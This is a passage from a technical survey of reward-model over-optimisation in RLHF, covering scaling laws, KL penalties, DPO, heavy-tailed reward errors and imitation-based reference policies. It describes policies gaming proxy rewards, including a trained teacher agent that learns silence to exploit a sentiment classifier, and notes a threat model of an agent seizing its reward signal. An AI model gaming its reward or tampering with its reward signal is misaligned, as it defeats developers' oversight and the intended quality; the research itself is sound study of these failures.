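Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the gold scores followed the formula. This was a demanding test because, for a reward model like the one in the table, nearly all of the decline lies in the new range. The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker. That formula extrapolated well from low divergences to high ones, but the researchers had already seen the high-divergence data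 when they chose it. It also can't be right near zero divergence, where its slope becomes infinite, though a version with a finite slope extrapolated worse.

### Why the gold score rises and then falls

Aouad and colleagues give a theoretical reason for the square root. Suppose the gold scores of the reference policy's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Shifting the whole distribution up by s standard deviations requires a KL divergence of s²/2 nats, the minimum needed to raise the average by that amount. A policy that moves K nats from the reference can therefore gain at most σ√(2K), however good its reward model is. With σ = 1 this ceiling is 1.41·d, and the α of 0.9 in the worked case is below the coefficient of 1.41.

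Noise in the proxy reward would make the gold score rise more slowly but would not make it fall. If the proxy is the gold score plus independent normal noise of equal variance, the gold score keeps rising at half the proxy's rate. Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between the initial slopes of the proxy and gold scores to this kind of noise. They expect the fall to happen because the proxy becomes less reliable as the policy's responses become less like the proxy's training examples.

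The proxy reward kept rising, roughly in line with d, so a developer watching only the proxy reward would have seen no sign that true reward had peaked.

### Reward-model size, data and policy size

Larger reward models were harder to exploit. With the policy and the data held constant, α and β changed roughly logarithmically with the reward model's size. In reinforcement learning, α could stay the same for every size, and only β had to fall as size increased. By the formulas above, a lower β makes the gold score peak higher and later. Gao and colleagues could therefore predict the best gold score for a reward model from its number of parameters.

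More comparison data also helped, but they found no equally clear rule for its effect. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons gave almost the same validation loss as one pass (0.684 against 0.686, where guessing gives 0.693), while a single pass over 8,000 comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model and found that the larger one did not over-optimise sooner. The larger policy started with better answers and had less to gain, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is surprising, since a more capable policy might be expected to find the reward model's errors faster, but the comparison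 covered only two sizes.

### The KL penalty as early stopping

In one set of runs, with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each, Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty and varied its strength. At any given divergence, the penalised policies had more proxy reward than the unpenalised ones. This fits the theory, because the optimal penalised policy has the most proxy reward possible for its divergence. But the extra proxy reward came with no measurable improvement in gold score at the same divergence.

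All the runs followed the same curve of gold score against KL, and a stronger penalty only made a run settle at an earlier point on it. A developer could have reached the same gold score by training without a penalty and stopping at that point.

An idealised calculation makes this less surprising. Suppose training starts from π_ref with no KL penalty, and each step multiplies every response's probability by exp(η · r), where r is the proxy reward and η is a small step size, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After k steps, the policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(kη · r). This is the optimal policy under a KL penalty with coefficient 1/(kη), so stopping earlier is equivalent to using a larger penalty. PPO only approximates these steps, which may be why the proxy rewards in the experiment differed while the gold scores did not.

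If the KL penalty only acts as early stopping, it can keep a policy from going past the peak in true reward, but it can't raise that peak. A penalty that is too strong also prevents some of the available improvement. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that restricting the policy to a smaller region around the reference policy still leaves it maximising a flawed reward.

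Gao and colleagues warn that this result "could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters", and they mostly used PPO's default settings. Their runs without a penalty were still restrained, because PPO limits each update, which slows the growth of the divergence. This indirect limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, and they could not explain why. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan later found a benefit from carefully tuned penalties. Lambert writes in his textbook that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL distance, which is the opposite of what Gao and colleagues measured.

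### Why KL cannot compare different optimisers

Reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence from the starting policy than best-of-n did, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. Best-of-n only selects among the starting policy's responses, and its divergence grows with the logarithm of n. Each reinforcement learning step updates the policy from the previous step, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

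Ten nats of best-of-n and 10 nats of PPO are different amounts of optimisation, because KL counts every change in the policy's probabilities, whether or not it affects the reward. A policy that switched from American to British spelling could add several nats over a long response without changing its proxy or gold score. A small, well-aimed change could also alter the policy's behaviour a great deal while adding little KL. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike. At first, reinforcement learning had a lower gold score than best-of-n at the same proxy score, but its gold score reached a higher peak.

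Closely related methods may reach similar reward at the same KL. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compared PPO on summarisation and dialogue with another reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a KL penalty. When the penalty coefficient was varied, the two algorithms had nearly the same curve of reward against KL. However, a reward model produced the scores, so the comparison does not show whether the true reward also matched.

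### Training on preferences without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. It uses the rearranged formula for the optimal penalised policy, in which a response's reward is the penalty coefficient β times its log-ratio, plus a constant for the prompt. The constant cancels when the rewards of two responses to the same prompt are subtracted, so training can raise the preferred response's log-ratio relative to the rejected one's. Because there is no separate proxy for the policy to exploit, one might hope that over-optimisation would disappear.

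Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that over-optimisation also occurs in algorithms that train directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. They trained open language models from the Pythia family, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. They used DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, each at seven values of β, which sets the strength of the KL penalty. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With weaker penalties, performance often peaked after only a quarter of the training data.

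The reinforcement learning law fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n law, fitted them about as well. The results therefore support the rise and fall but don't show which of the two formulas is better.

Model size mattered more here than for Gao and colleagues' policies. At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its reference model and started to over-optimise almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. The two results may be compatible, because in DPO the policy also serves as its own reward model, so a larger policy is also a better reward model.

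A policy trained with DPO can go wrong even without a reward model to exploit. Suppose three responses are possible, and the data contain two contradictory comparisons, one ranking the first response above the second and the other ranking it below. The DPO loss depends only on how the first two compare with each other. A policy that splits its probability equally between them reaches the minimum, but so does one that gives nearly all its probability to the third response, which nobody judged, and splits the rest equally. Real datasets cover a tiny part of all possible responses, so they leave many such gaps. The loss does not use responses sampled from the policy, so its β does not directly limit how far the policy moves.

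The training statistics were not useful for predicting the decline. For models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between win rate and how accurately the policy's implied rewards predicted the human choices. Correcting for length changed the curve but did not remove the decline. Rafailov and colleagues also saw similar trends with Gemma2-2b on a dialogue dataset.

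### Experiments with larger models in 2025 and 2026

The rise and fall has held up in later experiments with much larger gold models, although few repeat the whole original design. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using language models as judges to choose between pairs of drafts. A 32-billion-parameter gold model rated the results on an Elo scale, which turns wins and losses in pairwise comparisons into a single number. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge, the gold rating climbed to 803, then fell to 501 by step 460.

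A better reward model can postpone the decline. *APLOT* (2025) tested 8-billion-parameter proxies against a 27-billion-parameter gold model. With its improved training method, the gold score rose steadily up to the end of the tested range, at 5 nats or about 400 samples, but it could still peak beyond that point.

The benefit of larger reward models also persists. Raychev and colleagues varied the judge from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters while keeping the policy at 4 billion. Among judges that gave only a verdict, the largest produced the best policy, so the gains continued even when the judge was larger than the policy. Among judges that first wrote out their reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter judge did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

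#### How much data the reward model needs

Aouad and colleagues give a rule for how the highest gold score depends on the amount of training data, which the original experiments lacked. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and applied best-of-n with n up to 8,192. The highest gold score grew with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons.

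M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and provide no information about any others. The best of 2M draws from a normal distribution is about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above the mean, so no policy can gain more than that from the data. Comparing this limit with the KL ceiling of √(2K) suggests a budget of about log M nats. A smaller budget leaves information unused, while a larger one lets the policy move further than the data can guide it. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the maximum gain from the data by only about a quarter.

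For the smallest proxy, this rule and growth with log M fit the data too similarly to tell apart, explaining 99.2% and 99.0% of the variation. For the larger proxies, statistical tests favour the square root. The rule also held roughly when random noise had reversed a third of the labels. However, Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted samples from the reference policy, so the rule is untested for policies trained by reinforcement learning.

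#### Accuracy on a fixed test set

Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two reward models with equal validation loss would be equally robust to optimisation. Later evidence is less favourable to this idea. In the story-writing experiments, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of human-written stories, but verdict-only judges trained policies with higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge were trained with different methods, so the reasoning itself may not have caused the difference. Raychev and colleagues also compared versions of the same judge from different points in its training, and one with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3%.

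*Chasing the Tail* (2025) offers a possible explanation. It calculates how different patterns of error in the proxy affect the win rate as KL grows. If the proxy makes its errors in scoring the best responses, the policy does well at low KL, but its win rate then collapses as KL grows. A fixed test set may contain few responses of that quality, so a reward model can score well on it and still fail on the responses the optimised policy produces.

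#### Policy size and KL budgets

The finding that larger policies do not over-optimise sooner is now in doubt. With a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before giving its verdict, Raychev and colleagues saw the two smallest policies peak near the end of training (about step 460), the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. With a verdict-only judge, larger policies simply reached higher ratings. These results don't directly contradict the original finding, because the peaks are measured in training steps and a larger policy could reach the same KL in fewer steps.

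KL budgets do not seem to carry over between model sizes. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained Pythia models with a bonus for varied output in place of the KL penalty. The 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised severely at divergences that the 1- and 6.9-billion-parameter models reached without immediate collapse. With an ordinary KL penalty, the largest model trained stably with only a small divergence.

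#### The penalty

These larger experiments support the early-stopping result indirectly but do not cleanly replicate it. Raychev and colleagues tried five penalty coefficients in an online form of DPO, which collects new comparisons as the policy changes. The weakest penalty produced the best stories according to the gold model, with a highest rating of 1,122 against 357 for the strongest penalty. Early stopping would produce this pattern if every run ended before the gold score peaked. Raychev and colleagues also plot the gold score against KL divergence, but the surviving KL records had been smoothed, so they do not treat the plot as a precise measure of the gold score available at each divergence.

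*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) found that policies trained with a KL penalty began to over-optimise fairly close to the reference at every coefficient tested. Policies trained with another method, which keeps them to responses like those the reward model was trained on, moved further from the reference without a decline in gold score. So other methods can raise the gold score at a given divergence, even if the KL penalty does not. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, likewise got higher win rates than with a KL penalty by steering training away from sharp peaks in the reward.

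#### Retraining the reward model

Developers can also collect new comparisons as the policy changes and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues used their law to predict the benefit. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k and the constants stay the same, the total gold score is

R(d) = k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Using k rounds instead of one gains βd · log k, so each new round adds less than the one before. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a 7-billion-parameter gold model but a policy of only 410 million parameters. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but some remained after four rounds in every version of the method. Gains tailed off after the third round in most versions. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones.

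#### How far to trust the gold models

All these curves plot a stand-in for the true reward, usually another model's score. The 32-billion-parameter gold model agreed with the votes of Reddit readers on 79% of held-out story pairs. An 8-billion-parameter one in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) matched 75.2% of the preferences in its validation data. Gao and colleagues note that their design can't capture a second kind of over-optimisation, in which the labels differ from what people really want.

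The story-writing experiments contain a possible case. Raychev and colleagues looked at the stories from one 4-billion-parameter policy at the point where the gold model rated it highest, and 94% began with the same line.

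## Why a policy close to its reference can still exploit the reward

Keeping a policy's KL divergence from its reference small may not make a flawed reward safe. When Gao and colleagues optimised policies against a reward model, true reward fell only after the policies had moved some distance from the reference, but two later papers give different reasons why staying close may not be enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if a reward's errors can be extreme enough, some policies gain unlimited proxy reward with almost no divergence. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines the reference policy, which only imitates people the developers trust and so may give some probability to things those people would never do.

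### Heavy-tailed errors

The proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of large values falls more slowly than exponentially. Formally, e^(at) · P(X > t) grows without limit as t rises, for every a > 0. Financial returns are a standard example. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

Kwa and colleagues show that the mean of a heavy-tailed distribution can be raised by any amount while keeping the KL divergence from the original distribution arbitrarily small. To prove this, they choose a high threshold t and raise the probability of scores above it to c/t, for some constant c. Each of those scores is at least t, so the mean rises by about c or more, whatever the threshold. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t) · ln[1/P(X > t)]. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the same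 gain requires less KL divergence at a higher threshold.

For example, suppose errors under the reference policy follow P(X > t) = t⁻³ for t above 1, which gives them a mean of 1.5. Take c = 10:

| Threshold t | Reference probability beyond t | New probability beyond t | KL (nats) | Largest possible rise in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 1.06 | 1.45 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
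| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 0.024 |

In every row, the mean error rises by about 10 if we count the error of each moved response as only t. If the tail keeps its shape, errors beyond t average 1.5t, and the mean rises by about 15. All four policies stay within the earlier limit on how common a rare behaviour can become, but that limit does not restrict how much each response adds to the proxy reward.

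If the tail is exponential instead, with P(X > t) = e⁻ᵗ, raising the mean by g takes at least g − ln(1 + g) nats, which is 7.6 nats for a gain of 10 and 12.2 for a gain of 15. The 0.15 nats in the second row would raise the mean by only 0.66.

The last column assumes that true reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, so a KL divergence of K nats can raise its mean by at most √(2K). As the threshold rises, this limit shrinks almost to zero while the gain in proxy reward stays the same. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It requires true reward to be light-tailed, but not independent of the error. True reward could also end up lower than under the reference policy.

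The result also applies to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text. Multiplying the probability of every response above the threshold by the same factor keeps their relative probabilities the same, so the divergence between the two policies equals the divergence between their score distributions. Measuring the divergence between the states the policies visit does not remove the problem.

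### Whether training would find such a policy

With a heavy-tailed reward, the formula for the optimal penalised policy does not apply because its normalising constant Z, the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy, is infinite for every β. No policy is best, because for any policy there is another with more proxy reward and less divergence. In practice, responses have limited length, so there are finitely many of them, rewards have a maximum and Z is finite. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it can take very large values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range.

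The theorem shows that such policies exist but not that training reaches them. A response with a reference probability of one in a billion would have only about a 1% chance of appearing in a run of 10 million samples, unless training first made it more likely. A policy might reach such responses in stages, if learning milder hacks made extreme ones more common. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary KL penalty, proxy reward and divergence would more likely both grow, which could still improve true reward.

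They are more worried about KL budgets, and about adjusting β to target a fixed divergence. They imagine a policy with three adjustable features: the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it hacks the reward, and how extreme its hacks are. More extreme hacks get more proxy reward but use more of the KL budget, so the policy has to diverge less elsewhere. Hacking less often would lose a lot of proxy reward, while letting ordinary answers slip back towards the reference policy's quality would lose little. They think true reward would therefore probably end up near its starting level, but they do not prove this.

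### Light-tailed errors and independence

Light-tailed errors can be harmless if they are also independent of true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that in this case, if true reward has no upper limit, the optimal penalised policy's true reward rises without limit as β approaches zero. The optimal policy's formula suggests why. Its factor exp[(V + X)/β] equals exp(V/β) multiplied by exp(X/β), so an independent error leaves the distribution of V the same as if V were the reward. If V is normal with a standard deviation of 1, its average rises by 1/β with or without the error. The error adds to the KL divergence but does not reduce the true reward obtained at a given β.

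*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar division for best-of-n when true reward is bounded and the error is independent. With normal errors, the selected responses approach the highest true reward available as n grows. With Laplace errors, which have exponential tails on both sides, true reward levels off below that maximum. With heavy-tailed errors, true reward eventually falls back to the reference policy's average, because an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality.

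In practice, a reward model's errors are probably not independent of true reward. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined seemed light-tailed, yet Gao and colleagues had seen true reward fall with similar models. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on true reward, for instance if responses with large errors share features that people dislike.

This dependence can do a lot of damage even when the errors are normally distributed. Suppose half the responses are good, with true reward 1, and half are bad, with true reward 0. The error in the score averages zero for both groups, but its standard deviation is 1 for good responses and 2 for bad ones. Among responses that score 2, good ones outnumber bad ones by two to one. Among those that score 5, bad ones outnumber good ones by about 65 to one, because the wider errors produce nearly all the extreme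 scores. Best-of-n with a large n would therefore do worse than choosing at random.

Gui and colleagues prove the general version, in which selection ends at the level of true reward where the errors are widest. They also simulate it with up to 512 samples per prompt. In one failing case, the proxy still ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly, which would look respectable on an ordinary reward-model test.

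Making the error average zero at every level of true reward is not enough either. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is a standard normal variable and the error has a variance of 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Nearly all extreme scores then come from unremarkable responses with large errors. (They give the limiting true reward as 0. It actually approaches 1, since responses near the top of the range need slightly less error to reach a high score, but it still stops growing.)

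Other theoretical work connects Goodhart's law to heavy tails. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, where it is harmful. They show that which form occurs depends on the tail of the error. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption of this earlier work. It finds that Goodhart's law is benign when true reward and error are jointly normal, even if they are correlated, and strong when the error is heavy-tailed and depends on true reward.

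In the comments on *catastrophic goodhart in rl with kl penalty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a critic objected that almost nothing can be predicted without assuming independence and asked why errors should have heavier tails than true reward. This is a fair criticism of the predictions about where training ends up. It has less force against the existence theorem, which doesn't assume independence but does assume that true reward has lighter tails than the errors.

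### Testing reward models for heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a small one built on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked approximately normally distributed, as did the smaller model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were harder to classify, but a policy that writes random tokens is not a realistic reference.

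Random sampling rarely finds extreme scores, so they also ran an automated search for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best sequence scored only 2.24, and the Llama model gave it a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from the reference and would gain less than 0.03 in average reward. Selecting the Llama model's better responses would gain far more at the same divergence.

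This is good evidence against heavy tails in the range tested, but it does not rule them out beyond that range. A sample of 16,000 responses gives little information about events rarer than one in 16,000, and the examples in the table start at one in a million. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Simulations by Gui and colleagues show how a heavy tail can go undetected. They drew errors from Student t-distributions, all of which are heavy-tailed. With the heaviest tails, true reward had clearly fallen within 512 samples, but with the lightest it was still rising at that point. They conclude that nobody should extrapolate a rising best-of-n curve beyond the number of responses tested.

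The shape of the scores may also be the wrong thing to examine. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations, all in code generation, the top-scoring eighth of responses was correct less often than average. In one of the six, selecting responses with a 7-billion-parameter Starling model reduced correctness as soon as there was more than one to choose from, and by 16.5 percentage points with 32 responses.

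The spread of the highest scores did not usefully predict where limiting n would improve results on held-out prompts. Its AUC was 0.355, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. Checking whether the highest-scoring responses were correct gave an AUC of 0.983, and ordinary ranking accuracy did almost as well, at 0.972. A developer therefore learns much more from checking whether the top-scoring responses are correct than from the spread of their scores.

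In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of heavy-tailed rewards. They raised each proxy score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign, which preserves the ranking but makes large scores much larger. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with a KL penalty and tracked its quality with a gold reward model. As the policy moved away from its reference, the proxy reward generally kept rising, but the gold score rose and then collapsed.

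In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a policy to attack a reward model with nonsensical token sequences. Rewards became heavy-tailed without any transformation, and the score from an independent reward model again rose and then fell under a KL penalty. Scores that look normal on ordinary text can therefore have heavy tails once a policy is trained to exploit the reward model's weaknesses. But the attack bypassed the normal text interface, so ordinary training may not find the same sequences.

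### Bounded rewards and a stricter divergence

The simplest defence against heavy tails is to limit the size of the reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, as they do with pass-or-fail verifiers, a policy K nats from its reference can raise the average reward by at most √(K/2). In the heavy-tailed example, 0.15 nats added at least 10 to the average reward. With rewards between 0 and 1, the same 0.15 nats could add at most about 0.27, and 0.0003 nats could add at most about 0.01.

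Bounding the reward prevents a policy from gaining unlimited reward while its divergence from the reference approaches zero, but it does not prevent ordinary over-optimisation. In the earlier worked example, the hack that came to dominate the policy had a reward of only 2. Bounding also does not help best-of-n if it preserves the order of the scores, because best-of-n uses only their ranking.

Clipping can also make the reward less accurate. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which should be sensitive to rare huge losses. Clipping would remove that sensitivity by counting every loss beyond some point the same. It does little harm in Atari games, where researchers have long clipped changes in score to between −1 and 1, because the score was never the designers' real goal.

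"Heavy-tailed" can have a different meaning in work on bounded rewards. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses it for rewards that bunch near their maximum, so its advice about heavy tails concerns a different situation.

Another option is to change how the penalty measures divergence. Zhang and colleagues use Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to responses whose probability has increased greatly. Its order-2 version is the logarithm of the sum of π(y)²/π_ref(y) over all responses. In the heavy-tailed example, it is 11.5 nats for the shift beyond 1,000 and 18.4 for the shift beyond a million, so the penalty rises instead of falling as the policy shifts towards more extreme scores. They prove that capping the Rényi divergence limits the gain in proxy reward for a broad family of heavy tails, though not for power laws such as t⁻³.

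In their experiments, the gold score under a Rényi penalty usually rose and then levelled off. But they used the same coefficient for every order, and Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, so some of the benefit may have come from a stronger penalty.

### A reference policy that only imitates trusted people

Cohen and colleagues find a weakness in KL penalties that does not depend on extreme rewards. Developers want the policy to stay close to the behaviour of people they trust to avoid at least certain bad outcomes. They have no formula for that behaviour, so they train a model to predict it and use the model as the reference. The policy may then diverge only slightly from the model but enormously from the people.

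Ordinary distances obey the triangle inequality: if two towns are each within 5 kilometres of a third, they are within 10 kilometres of each other. KL divergence has no such rule. Suppose trusted people never insult a customer, the reference policy does so 1% of the time, and the trained policy does so 5% of the time:

| Divergence | Nats |
|---|---|
| From people to reference policy, KL(people ‖ π_ref) | 0.010 |
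| From trained policy to reference policy, KL(π ‖ π_ref) | 0.041 |
| From trained policy to people, KL(π ‖ people) | infinite |

Training a predictive model reduces the divergence in the first row, and the KL penalty limits the divergence in the second, but neither controls the divergence in the third row, which is the one that matters for safety.

A better predictor would give the insult a lower probability, but it should not rule out behaviour merely because its training data contain no example. In an unfamiliar situation, where it is uncertain what people would do, a careful imitator has to spread its probability across the possibilities. An optimiser can then select whichever of them earns the most reward.

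### Unprecedented events

Cohen and colleagues make this argument precise for an idealised imitator that uses Solomonoff induction. The imitator considers every computable hypothesis about how the trusted people choose their actions. Each extra bit in a hypothesis's shortest program halves the hypothesis's starting weight, and Bayes' rule updates the weights as data arrive. The imitator's prediction is the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions.

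For every hypothesis about people's behaviour, we can write a twin. If the original is that people act helpfully, the twin is that they act helpfully until the first day of 2040 and then do whatever maximises the reward. Both hypotheses make the same predictions before 2040, so earlier data cannot favour one over the other. The twin's only disadvantage is that its program is longer, because it has to describe the triggering event, the reward and a search for a good plan.

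If the twin needs Δ extra bits, its weight stays at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's. Once the event happens, the imitator therefore assigns the reward-maximising plan a probability of at least 2^(−Δ), and a policy that follows the plan diverges from the imitator by at most Δ bits, or about 0.69Δ nats. For an illustrative 20 extra bits, the limit is 13.9 nats, though a real search program would probably need more bits. The limit covers everything the policy does after the event, however long it runs.

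More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events harder to find. Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens very slowly, because the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem matters for safety only if near-maximal reward is dangerous, for instance because an agent could get it by taking control of its own reward signal. It also assumes an agent capable of finding such a plan and an imitator that cannot be computed. Real language models are not Solomonoff inductors, and the theorem does not give a safe number of nats for them. Cohen and colleagues argue that the idealised imitator is still informative because it represents extremely careful and open-minded prediction, so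 its failure is a warning about increasingly capable predictors.

They don't conclude that KL divergence is the wrong measure. A limit on total variation distance, which adds up differences in probability without taking ratios, would be worse even with a perfect reference, because the best policy under it would increase the probability of only those actions that maximise reward. Finite KL divergence at least guarantees that anything impossible under the reference stays impossible.

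### The silent teacher

To see whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral-8x7B played the student and also served as the teacher's reference policy. After each student reply, a sentiment classifier gave the teacher a reward between 0 and 1, higher for more positive replies. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

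A KL penalty with a fixed coefficient was hard to tune. When the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty became too small to matter, but a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. Cohen and colleagues instead designed a policy network that could not exceed a set KL budget for the whole conversation. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, then discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

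With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave its empty replies a neutral score of 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewarded replies into the 256 tokens. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the teacher to change the spacing or guarantee the student's silence, but it used most of that budget to move towards the same behaviour.

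Most of the KL divergence came from the first few empty replies. After several of them, the reference model also gave further empty replies a high probability, so continuing the pattern added little divergence. The theorem's proof has the same structure, in which switching to a simple behaviour adds a one-off amount of divergence and continuing it adds very little.

Cohen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo to compare transcripts from the reference model and the trained agents:

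| Comparison | Which teacher was better? | Which was more complex or unpredictable? |
|---|---|---|
| Reference against 10-nat agent | 84.7% to 15.3% | 71.0% to 29.0% |
| Reference against 20-nat agent | 88.7% to 11.3% | 96.0% to 4.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 82.3% to 17.7% | 85.7% to 14.3% |

The judge usually preferred the less optimised teacher. These are one weak model's opinions, but the transcripts make the failure obvious without them.

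A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from human behaviour than from the model trained to imitate it. But they didn't measure this, and silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward. The experiment therefore supports the claim that an optimiser can amplify simple, unlikely behaviour, but not the claim that reward-maximising plans are simple in general.

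### Total KL and KL per token

The teacher experiment shows how averaging KL over tokens can hide a large change in behaviour. The 20-nat budget was enough to change the teacher's behaviour completely, but it is only about 0.08 nats per token over the 256-token transcript.

Cohen and colleagues also ran longer conversations with the same total budget, so the divergence per token was lower. Empty replies were still about as frequent with the 10-nat budget, and they were more frequent with the 20-nat budget. Once the agent had used the divergence needed to start the pattern, a longer conversation only gave it more time to continue.

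Developers who hold KL per token constant allow more total divergence as tasks get longer. At 0.08 nats per token, the total over a 10,000-token task is 800 nats, far more than the few nats that can make a rare behaviour common. Cohen and colleagues advise thinking in terms of total KL.

KL counts useful changes as well as harmful ones, so a limit on total KL that is tight enough to prevent a switch to harmful behaviour could also prevent much of the improvement that training is meant to produce.

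### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference policy as a remedy. Their pessimistic imitator considers every hypothesis about people's behaviour that remains plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses assigns to it. If the hypotheses disagree, these minimum probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability.

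For example, suppose two equally plausible hypotheses describe how a teacher would respond:

| Response | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Ordinary Bayesian imitator | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encourage the student | 70% | 60% | 65% | 60% |
| Correct a mistake | 30% | 20% | 25% | 20% |
| Say nothing | 0% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 20% |

The ordinary imitator gives silence a 10% probability, which an optimiser could increase. The pessimistic imitator gives silence zero probability, so no policy with a finite KL divergence from that imitator can choose it.

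If the imitator keeps the hypothesis that correctly describes the trusted people, the imitator never gives an action more probability than they would. A policy's divergence from the people is therefore no larger than its divergence from the imitator, so a policy within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the people. This bound holds even though KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Keeping more hypotheses makes it more likely that the correct one is included, but it also creates more disagreement among them and more requests for help.

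These requests should become rarer over time. An earlier theorem by Cohen and two other colleagues shows that the cube of the request probability has a finite sum over all time steps. That still allows many requests. For example, a probability equal to one over the square root of the step number would satisfy the theorem but produce about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

Nobody can yet build the pessimistic imitator, because the exact version has to weigh every computable hypothesis and no practical approximation has the same guarantee. An ordinary language model gives a single prediction without listing the plausible alternatives. Developers could train several models and take the lowest probability from each, but the models might all make the same mistake. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this approach where the outcome could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong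 argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities.

Even a working version would have drawbacks. It might find so much disagreement that it could do little except ask for help. A policy tied closely to human behaviour would miss some of the ways a system could outperform people. The working version would also offer no protection against bad actions that the trusted people sometimes took themselves.

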